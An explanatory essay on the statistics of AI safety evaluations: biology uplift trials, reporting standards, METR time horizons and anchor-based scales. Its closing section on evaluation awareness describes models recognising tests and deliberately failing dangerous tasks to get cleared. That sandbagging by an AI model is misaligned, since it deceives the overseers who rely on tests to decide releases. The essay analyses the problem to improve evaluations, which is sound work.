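For a 95% interval with ten people per group, *t* is about 2.1. Anthropic did not define its ± figures. If they are standard deviations among participants, each standard error is 13/√10, or 4.1 points. For a ratio of 2.8, the left side is 7 and the right side is about 26, so 2.8 is well inside the interval. The table also shows the interval if the ± figures are instead 95% margins of error for the averages, and the intervals for larger groups with the same averages and spread.

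| People per group | Interval if ± is a standard deviation | Interval if ± is a 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.8 to 3.9 | 1.6 to 5.0 |
| 30 | 2.1 to 3.1 | 1.9 to 3.5 |
| 100 | 2.3 to 2.8 | 2.2 to 3.0 |

Even under the more favourable reading, a trial of a model with a true ratio of 2.8 would produce an estimate of 2.53 or lower more than a quarter of the time. Anthropic was therefore right not to clear Opus 4 on this result.

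Whether the trial supports clearing Sonnet 4 depends on what ± means. The model's interval is 1.2 to 2.6 under the first reading, which supports clearing it, and 1.0 to 3.3 under the second, which does not. Anthropic also compared both models with the same small control group, so if that group happened to do unusually well, both ratios came out too low. Anthropic had other evidence about Sonnet 4, including tests without human participants.

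### Eight weeks in a laboratory

A written plan cannot show whether a novice could carry it out. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, report the largest randomised trial of that question so far, run by the research organisation Active Site. They recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience and randomly assigned 76 to use the internet alone. The other 77 could also use AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants attended up to 39 four-hour sessions and worked without instruction on five harmless tasks that together resembled the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence.

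Four people in the model group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed the three core tasks, which was the main outcome. The ratio was 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The models seemed to help more with parts of the work. In the cell culture task, 68.8% of the model group and 55.3% of the internet group succeeded, a difference that was not quite significant. The model group was also ahead at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

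The trial had low power because far fewer people completed the tasks than expected. The planners had assumed success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them, a ratio of 2.1, and the interval for the main outcome includes that ratio. A trial would need about 350 people per group to have a 90% chance of detecting a doubling of the success rate from 6.6%.

The trial was more informative about the difference between the two success rates. The published counts give a 95% interval for the difference of about −10 to +7 percentage points, and the upper end is well below the 22 points the planners had expected. The difference is arguably the better measure of danger because it shows how many more people could succeed with a model.

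The upper limit of 2.62 is below Anthropic's cut-off of 2.8, but one more success in the model group would have raised it to about 3.1. A cut-off for written plans may also be wrong for laboratory work. One way to choose a better one is to estimate how a given result would change real-world risk. In Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters predicted that if a repeat of this trial found a fivefold uplift, the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak would be twice as high.

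Ratios are also unreliable when success is rare. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, treat an infinite ratio, where only people with the model succeed, as a sign that the model has given them a new capability. But a useless model can produce an infinite ratio by chance. If 6.6% of people succeed with or without the model, about a quarter of trials with ten people per group would have no successes in the control group and at least one in the model group.

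### A trial with a 2026 model

In April 2026, Anthropic reported a trial of Claude Mythos Preview that used a fixed cut-off instead of a ratio. Biologists with PhDs but no weapons expertise had 16 hours to write a laboratory protocol for recovering a virus. Graders checked each protocol for 18 possible critical failures, each enough to make the procedure fail. Anthropic would have considered the result notable if the group using the model averaged fewer than 1.8 critical failures per protocol.

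The twelve people using Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for the ten people using Claude Opus 4.6. The best protocol from the Mythos group had two failures, so the group was clearly on the safe side of the cut-off. This conclusion did not depend on the control group, which had only six people.

But an attacker needs only one good protocol, so there could be a danger even if the average protocol fails. None of the twelve biologists wrote a protocol without a critical failure, which puts a 95% upper limit of 22% on the share of similar biologists who could. Mythos Preview also averaged 4.0 failures in five runs on its own, so people using the model did no better than the model alone. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend including a model-only condition in every uplift trial, which allows this comparison.

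Anthropic's successive trials are difficult to compare. People using the older Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6 failures, fewer than those using Opus 4.6, but they could spread their 16 hours over four days instead of three. Because trials take longer than automated tests, Anthropic also ran the Mythos trial on an earlier version of the model and relied on automated tests to show that the released version had similar capabilities.

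### Which trial methods carry over?

Registration, random assignment and blinded grading carry over almost unchanged. Hong and colleagues registered their main outcome before the trial began and their full analysis plan before anyone linked results to groups. An independent statistician assigned the participants, and staff mixed samples from both groups before grading. These precautions mattered because the researchers changed some of the success criteria. After the trial ended, they cut the required virus yield to a fifth of the original because they realised that participants had received too little material to reach it. Like the remdesivir investigators, they made the change without knowing which group it would help.

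Anthropic's description of the Opus 4 trial does not mention registration, random assignment or blinded grading. A company could adopt all three without recruiting more participants. Public registration might reveal dangerous details, so Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that government AI institutes keep confidential registrations and review the methods in advance.

Participants can tell whether they have a model, and those who know they lack one may try less hard. Giving each person more tasks also does not make up for having few participants. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), ten people without a science background completed many computer-based tasks over two months, but the results still depended on the abilities of those ten people.

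Interim looks are less useful in a trial like Active Site's, where everyone started together. Stopping early would have saved little money and cut off novices who were still learning. The combined completion rate for both groups could have shown that the trial was too small, but the researchers could have enlarged it only if recruitment had been continuing. A monitoring committee could review interim results and decide how to deal with dangerous findings. Active Site's advisory board advised on the design and authorised publication, but it included representatives of two funders, one of them the Frontier Model Forum.

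Vaccaro and colleagues recommend that trials have a 95% chance of detecting the smallest uplift that would raise safety concerns, and give a ratio of 5 as an example. That ratio is too high for a company that considers only ratios up to 2.8 acceptable, because a trial sized to detect a ratio of 5 could easily miss a ratio of 3. They also give more useful advice, which is to test whether uplift lies within a stated limit, much as non-inferiority tests do for medical software.

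### The moving baseline

Anthropic says it measures uplift against what people could achieve with 2023 tools, but a control group recruited in 2026 uses the internet as it is then. Hong and colleagues blocked AI tools on the control group's devices and network, though four of the 76 people still reported using them occasionally. Even with chatbots blocked, a control group can still read web pages that people wrote with AI help.

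Suppose better public tools had raised the control group's score in the Opus 4 trial from 25% to 40%. If the Opus 4 group had still scored 63%, the ratio would have fallen from 2.5 to 1.6, even though the model was just as capable.

Comparing a model with current tools shows what its release would add, and comparing it with the tools of 2023 shows the total change since then. A company that compared each model only with current tools could approve a series of models that each look safe. If each of three generations gave people 1.5 times the success they had with existing public tools, and then became a public tool itself, the total uplift would be 3.4-fold. The same drift occurs when a maker of medical software compares each update only with the last one.

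A fixed cut-off for the model group's performance, like the one in the Mythos trial, avoids this problem. A control group is still useful for showing how hard the task is without a model.

### Can a result carry forward to the next model?

Active Site's trial ended in August 2025, and its results came out in February 2026. One of the trial's organisers noted, in an account published by METR (2026), that four new frontier models launched during the trial. Participants in the model group gained access to GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 partway through and could switch between companies' models at any time, so the result does not apply to any single model.

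A trial for every release would be impractical. This one cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, although adding another model is fairly easy once participants are in place. METR's author proposes either a trial about every six months, with benchmarks for the releases in between, or a continuous trial that keeps recruiting as new models appear. The author accepts that this works only if the company can tighten safeguards later and the risk in the meantime is tolerable, which rules out models whose weights anyone can download.

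As with training checkpoints, a finding of substantial uplift is more likely to hold for the next model than a finding of none, since that model may not make the mistakes that held people back. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) report that this had already happened, based on a study of Active Site's transcripts and laboratory notebooks. They examined a task in which participants had to choose the right materials and method before starting hands-on work.

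The original analysis counted 56 people in the model group as requesting the right materials, but many had also requested wrong ones, and only 29 used the right materials and method in their last attempt. Twelve of those 29 succeeded, a rate of 41% rather than the 21% implied by 12 out of 56, so hands-on skill was less of a barrier than it had seemed. The models often gave wrong advice, and models from 2026 no longer made several of the same mistakes. If all 60 people who requested materials had chosen correctly and 41% had succeeded, about 25 would have completed the task instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, since those who chose correctly may also have been better at the practical work, but it shows why the 2025 result can't be used to conclude that a 2026 model is below the threshold.

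A company could use the same approach to decide when an old result no longer applies. It would give the new model the questions that participants asked in the last trial, and would stop relying on the old result if the new model corrected the errors that had held them back.

Vaccaro and colleagues propose using the results of past trials to predict a new model's uplift from its benchmark scores. This would need many comparable trials, and there are few. In its Opus 4 document, Anthropic gave uplift ratios for only three models, including 1.53 for the older Claude Sonnet 3.7 under an updated rubric. Three results are too few to estimate how uplift varies with scores on several benchmarks, particularly when each ratio is uncertain.

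Anthropic no longer extends its conclusions about older models to newer ones. In September 2026, the Florida radio station WDBO quoted the company as saying that its 2025 models had been well below the threshold for meaningfully helping a sophisticated user with dangerous biological research, but that the evidence for its current models was "no longer certain".

### What companies disclose

People outside a company rely on what it publishes to judge a trial or decide whether its result still applies. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, with 28 criteria. Under the standard, a company should explain which threat a test concerns, how it built and graded the test, how it elicited the model's abilities and how well people do on the same test. It should also report the uncertainty in its results, which scores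 would rule a capability in or out, and what evidence would prove its conclusion wrong. If some details are too dangerous to publish, an independent body can confirm that it has seen them. The standard assesses only the reporting, so a company could meet it with a poor test.

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied the standard to the documents for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 models and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Eight of the 23 criteria were fully met by at least one document, and another eight were partly met by at least one. No document met the other seven, which included giving an example question, describing elicitation in full and stating what would prove the conclusions wrong. For any single test, Anthropic's document at least partly met no more than 11 of 23 criteria, and Google DeepMind's no more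 than 5 of 19. These were among the most detailed documents available at the time, so ordinary practice was probably worse.

Missing details in a test report can hide real progress. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on a version of a virology test where the model picks one correct answer. The test's developer later found that o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35% on a harder version, which requires the model to pick every correct answer. OpenAI had said which version it used but not how that choice might affect the results.

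The first version of STREAM gives only preliminary guidance on uplift trials, and Reed and colleagues did not assess them. By similar criteria, Anthropic's account of the Opus 4 trial was useful but incomplete. Anthropic reported the cut-offs, the average scores and the name of the grader, but not the exact size of each group or what ± meant. With those two details, readers could have worked out whether the trial supported clearing Sonnet 4.

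## Comparing models when the tests change: METR's time horizon

The automated tests that companies rely on between uplift trials change almost as often as the models, as OpenAI's cybersecurity benchmarks did. When two models are given different tests, the difference between their scores reflects both the models' abilities and the tests' difficulty. METR tries to avoid this problem with its time horizon, which measures ability in hours of human work instead of the percentage of tasks solved.

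A model's 50% time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. The model is usually several times faster than the person on tasks it completes, so a horizon of two hours does not mean that it works for two hours.

### From human times to an interval

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can score them.

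1. Pay professionals to attempt each task, and take the geometric mean of their successful times. Successes in one hour and in four hours give a length of two hours. For tasks without reliable human times, use other figures, such as experts' estimates.
2. Run the model on each task six times and mark every attempt as a success or a failure.
3. Fit a curve for the chance of success, *P*, on a task that takes a person time *t*.
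4. Find the length at which the curve crosses 50%. This is the horizon, *h*.

The curve, from *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), is

log(*P*/(1 − *P*)) = *β* · (log₂ *h* − log₂ *t*)

where *β* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If *β* is 0.7 and the horizon is 4 hours, the model should complete 80% of one-hour tasks, 20% of 16-hour tasks and 10% of 35-hour tasks. An attacker who can try many times may care more about the 10% figure than the 50% one. But METR (2026) warns that a curve with only two parameters cannot fit its top and bottom separately. A model that gets better at hard tasks can even end up with a lower 80% horizon.

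To calculate an interval, METR draws task families at random, so that some appear more than once and others not at all. It then draws tasks from those families, and model runs from those tasks. It fits the curve again, repeats the process many times, and takes the middle 95% of the results as the interval. Resampling whole families is important because a model's results tend to be alike on similar tasks, and on repeated runs of the same task. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), a statistical review of METR's data, found that all of a model's runs on a task had the same result 83% of the time. The expected figure would have been about 60% if the runs had been independent.

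### Models that outran the longest tasks

The first five rows below come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026. The last comes from Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) and is not strictly comparable, because METR corrected a mistake in its fitting method in March.

| Model | 50% time horizon | 95% interval | Upper limit divided by lower |
|---|---|---|---|
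| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes | 4.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 60 minutes | 32 to 106 minutes | 3.3 |
| o3 | 121 minutes | 74 to 201 minutes | 2.7 |
| GPT-5 | 214 minutes | 117 to 480 minutes | 4.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 320 minutes | 170 to 729 minutes | 4.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours | 12.5 |

The interval for Opus 4.6 is so wide because METR had few tasks that the model could not do. Only 31 of the 228 tasks took people eight hours or longer, and METR had measured human times for just five of those. No task took more than about 30 hours, so the interval's upper limit of 66 hours is more than twice the length of the longest task.

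Easy tasks do not make up for this shortage. On a logistic curve, the information a task gives about a model's ability is proportional to *P*(1 − *P*), which is 0.25 for a task the model solves half the time and 0.0475 for one it solves 95% of the time. About five of the easier tasks therefore give as much information as one of the harder ones. The blog post *How to game the METR plot* pointed out that one or two extra successes could raise a horizon significantly when the relevant length range contained only 14 tasks.

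The newsletter Understanding AI noted that the estimate for Opus 4.6 was twice the estimate for GPT-5.2, released only two months earlier. The lower limit for Opus 4.6, 5.3 hours, is below GPT-5.2's estimate of about 6 hours, so the interval alone is not enough to conclude that Opus 4.6 was better. But the interval probably overstates the uncertainty in this comparison, because both models attempted largely the same tasks, and an unusually easy set would have raised both estimates.

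That overlap is less helpful to a company with a threshold, because the company has to compare one model with a fixed number. Suppose a policy cleared a model only if its whole interval lay below a threshold of 24 hours. Opus 4.5 would pass, because its upper limit is about 12 hours, but Opus 4.6 would not, even though its estimate is half the threshold.

In May 2026, METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart with a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR warned that these capabilities are also becoming harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added far longer tasks and more open-ended ones. In one task, models had to design new AI evaluations,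 and METR's staff considered none of the results useful. Longer tasks should narrow the intervals, but adding them changes the test again.

### The same models on a new set of tasks

METR had already shown how much such a change can matter. In January 2026 it added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53 others, which took the total from 170 to 228. It also moved to different software for running the tests. Then it measured 14 of its 33 models again. These are the changes it listed:

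| Model | Old tasks | New tasks | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 5.4 minutes | 3.5 minutes | −35% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 8.5 minutes | 3.6 minutes | −57% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 56 minutes | 60 minutes | +7% |
| o3 | 94 minutes | 121 minutes | +29% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 minutes | 101 minutes | +18% |
| GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes | +11% |

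The models had not changed. METR attributed most of the movement in their estimates to the new tasks and to random variation between runs, and only a little to the software. Most of the new estimates fell within the old intervals, but this is weak evidence of stability because those intervals allow for an entirely new set of tasks, and METR had kept 155 of the original 170. The estimates rose for all five models from 2025 and fell for both older ones, so the revision seems to have systematically widened the gap between older and newer models. The estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131.

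METR considered the new set an improvement and accepted a slight change in the quantity it was estimating. That is reasonable for research on trends, but the new tasks would have moved GPT-5 from below to above a company's three-hour threshold. A company that required the whole interval to be below three hours would have avoided the reversal, because GPT-5's upper limit on the old tasks was already 281 minutes.

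The company could also convert the threshold to the new tasks. On the old tasks, three hours falls between the estimates for GPT-5 and Opus 4.5. The same relative position between their new estimates, on a logarithmic scale, is about 4.1 hours. If the company left the number at three hours, it would tighten the threshold to the equivalent of about two hours on the old tasks, by the same method, without anyone deciding to. The conversion is only as accurate as the estimates for the two models, so the company should report results on both sets of tasks for a while, as it should after rewording a threshold.

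The human times are another weak point. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalyzed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* and found that allowing for uncertainty in these times widened the intervals by 14%. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, so it is robust to errors in the human times, but the January revision shows that it depends on the choice of tasks.

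### Anchor tasks and a common scale

Exam boards face the same problem every year, since they cannot reuse last year's exam but want this year's grades to mean the same as last year's. One solution is to put some of the same questions, called anchor items, in both exams. If this year's students do better on the anchor items, they are probably more able. If they do equally well on the anchor items but worse on the rest, the new questions are probably harder.

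Item response theory turns this into a calculation. It gives each test-taker an ability, *C*, and each question a difficulty, *D*, and in its simplest form the chance of a correct answer is

*P* = 1 / (1 + e^−(*C* − *D*))

Suppose an old model solves 50% of an old test, and a new model solves 50% of a new one. Both also attempt a set of equally difficult anchor tasks, where the old model scores 50% and the new one 73%. A score of 73% corresponds to an ability one unit above the tasks' difficulty, so the new model is one unit more able than the old one. Since it solved only half of the new test, that test must be about one unit harder than the old test.

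This takes many anchors. With 20 anchor tasks and one independent attempt at each, the 95% margin on that one-unit difference would be about ±1.3 units, and with 100 it would be about ±0.6. Errors also add up along a chain of tests, as they do along a chain of model comparisons, so it helps to keep some of the original anchors in every test.

METR's method does not use anchors of this kind. It measures a task's difficulty by how long people need to complete it, so it assumes that a new two-hour task is about as hard for a model as an old one. The January revision suggests that this is only roughly true. Nguyen and Fithian used item response theory to estimate how hard the tasks were for models, and found hardly any increase in difficulty between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold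 increases. They also see no reason to expect longer tasks to follow the pattern of the existing ones. A company that sets an alert threshold at, say, a quarter of its capability threshold cannot assume that the two doublings between them always represent the same amount of progress.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The research group Epoch AI applies item response theory to whole benchmarks. Its Epoch Capabilities Index combines 41 benchmarks into one scale, using models tested on several of them to estimate how difficult each one is. These shared models serve as anchor items, so the index can compare two models that were never tested on the same benchmark, as long as other models connect their tests.

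The method estimates an ability for each model, and a difficulty and a slope for each benchmark. A benchmark with a steep slope separates models well over a narrow range and then saturates quickly. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, also uses the scale to look for sudden accelerations in progress.

The result assumes, among other things, that a single number can describe a model's ability. A general score is often the wrong measure for a capability threshold, because a model trained heavily on virology could become dangerous while that score barely changed. The same objection applies to Anthropic's version of the index. A company could build a separate scale from biology tests alone, but it would have far fewer tests to link together.

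Anchors must also stay equally difficult. If a new model is no more able than the old one but has memorised the answers to 46% of the anchor tasks, it will score 73% on them, as in the example above. The company would wrongly conclude that the model had improved and that the new test was harder, which could lead to a false alarm. A fault that lowers the new model's score on the anchors, such as one caused by a change in software, has the opposite effect and could lead to a false clearance. When METR ran its old tasks on the new system, o3's estimated horizon fell from 94 minutes to 78, and METR found evidence that the old system had drawn out slightly more of that model's ability. Epoch AI lists like-for-like comparison of benchmark scores as work it still has to do.

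Another weakness is that too few tests link Anthropic's data to Epoch's public data for their scores to be directly comparable, according to *Epoch AI*, an outside summary. Epoch AI also estimates every model's ability and every test's difficulty together, from results it periodically updates, so a model's score can change even if no one retests that model. A company using such an index would need to commit to one version before testing.

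An index value also has no meaning outside the scale, which is the tradeoff for including many more tests. A policymaker can picture three hours of expert work, but would have to translate a value of 150 back into benchmark results, and then into what a person could do with the model.

### When a model recognises the test

Patients in a trial behave differently because they know they are being watched. Patients on the drug and on the placebo both know this, so most of the effect cancels out when researchers compare the groups. A capability test compares a model with a fixed threshold, so there is no control group to cancel the effect if recognising the test changes the model's behaviour.

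Models now very often consider whether they are being tested. Claude Mythos 5.2 did so in 96% of runs in one test before release, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). A model can consider this without deliberately holding back on the test. The figure would also be more informative alongside the rate in ordinary use, because a model that wondered about this just as often with real users would not be telling tests apart from real work.

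A model's recognition that it is being tested matters for a determination only if it changes the result. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, separates a model's awareness of a test from its tendency to behave the same way regardless. Anthropic examined the internal activity of its models during automated audits of their behaviour. In 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, it found signs that the model treated the situation as a test and that this shaped a concrete choice. The figures for three earlier models were between 32% and 36%. cheema objects that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how much this changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

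A rising rate is a particular problem for comparisons between models. Anchor tasks work only if their difficulty is the same for every model. If a newer model recognises them more often and holds back, the comparison will understate both the model's ability and the new test's difficulty.

More samples cannot correct this. If recognition lowers a model's average score by *b*, and a single run has a variance of *σ*², the average squared error of a test with *n* independent runs is

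*b*² + *σ*²/*n*

More runs shrink only the second term, and they can make a false clearance more likely. Suppose a model would succeed on 8% of dangerous tasks in real use, recognises the test in 96% of runs, and fails on purpose in half of those. Its success rate in the test is then about 4.2%. Because this is below a 5% safety level, more trials make the binomial test more likely to clear the model falsely. The probability is about 12% with 153 trials, 32% with 1,000 and 99% with 10,000.

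Estimating *b* requires a different experiment. Testers could prepare two versions of each task, one that is obviously a test and one that looks like ordinary work, and assign runs to them at random. A higher success rate on the disguised version would show that recognising a test lowers the model's score, and roughly by how much. Finding no difference would be harder to interpret, because the model may have recognised both versions as tests.
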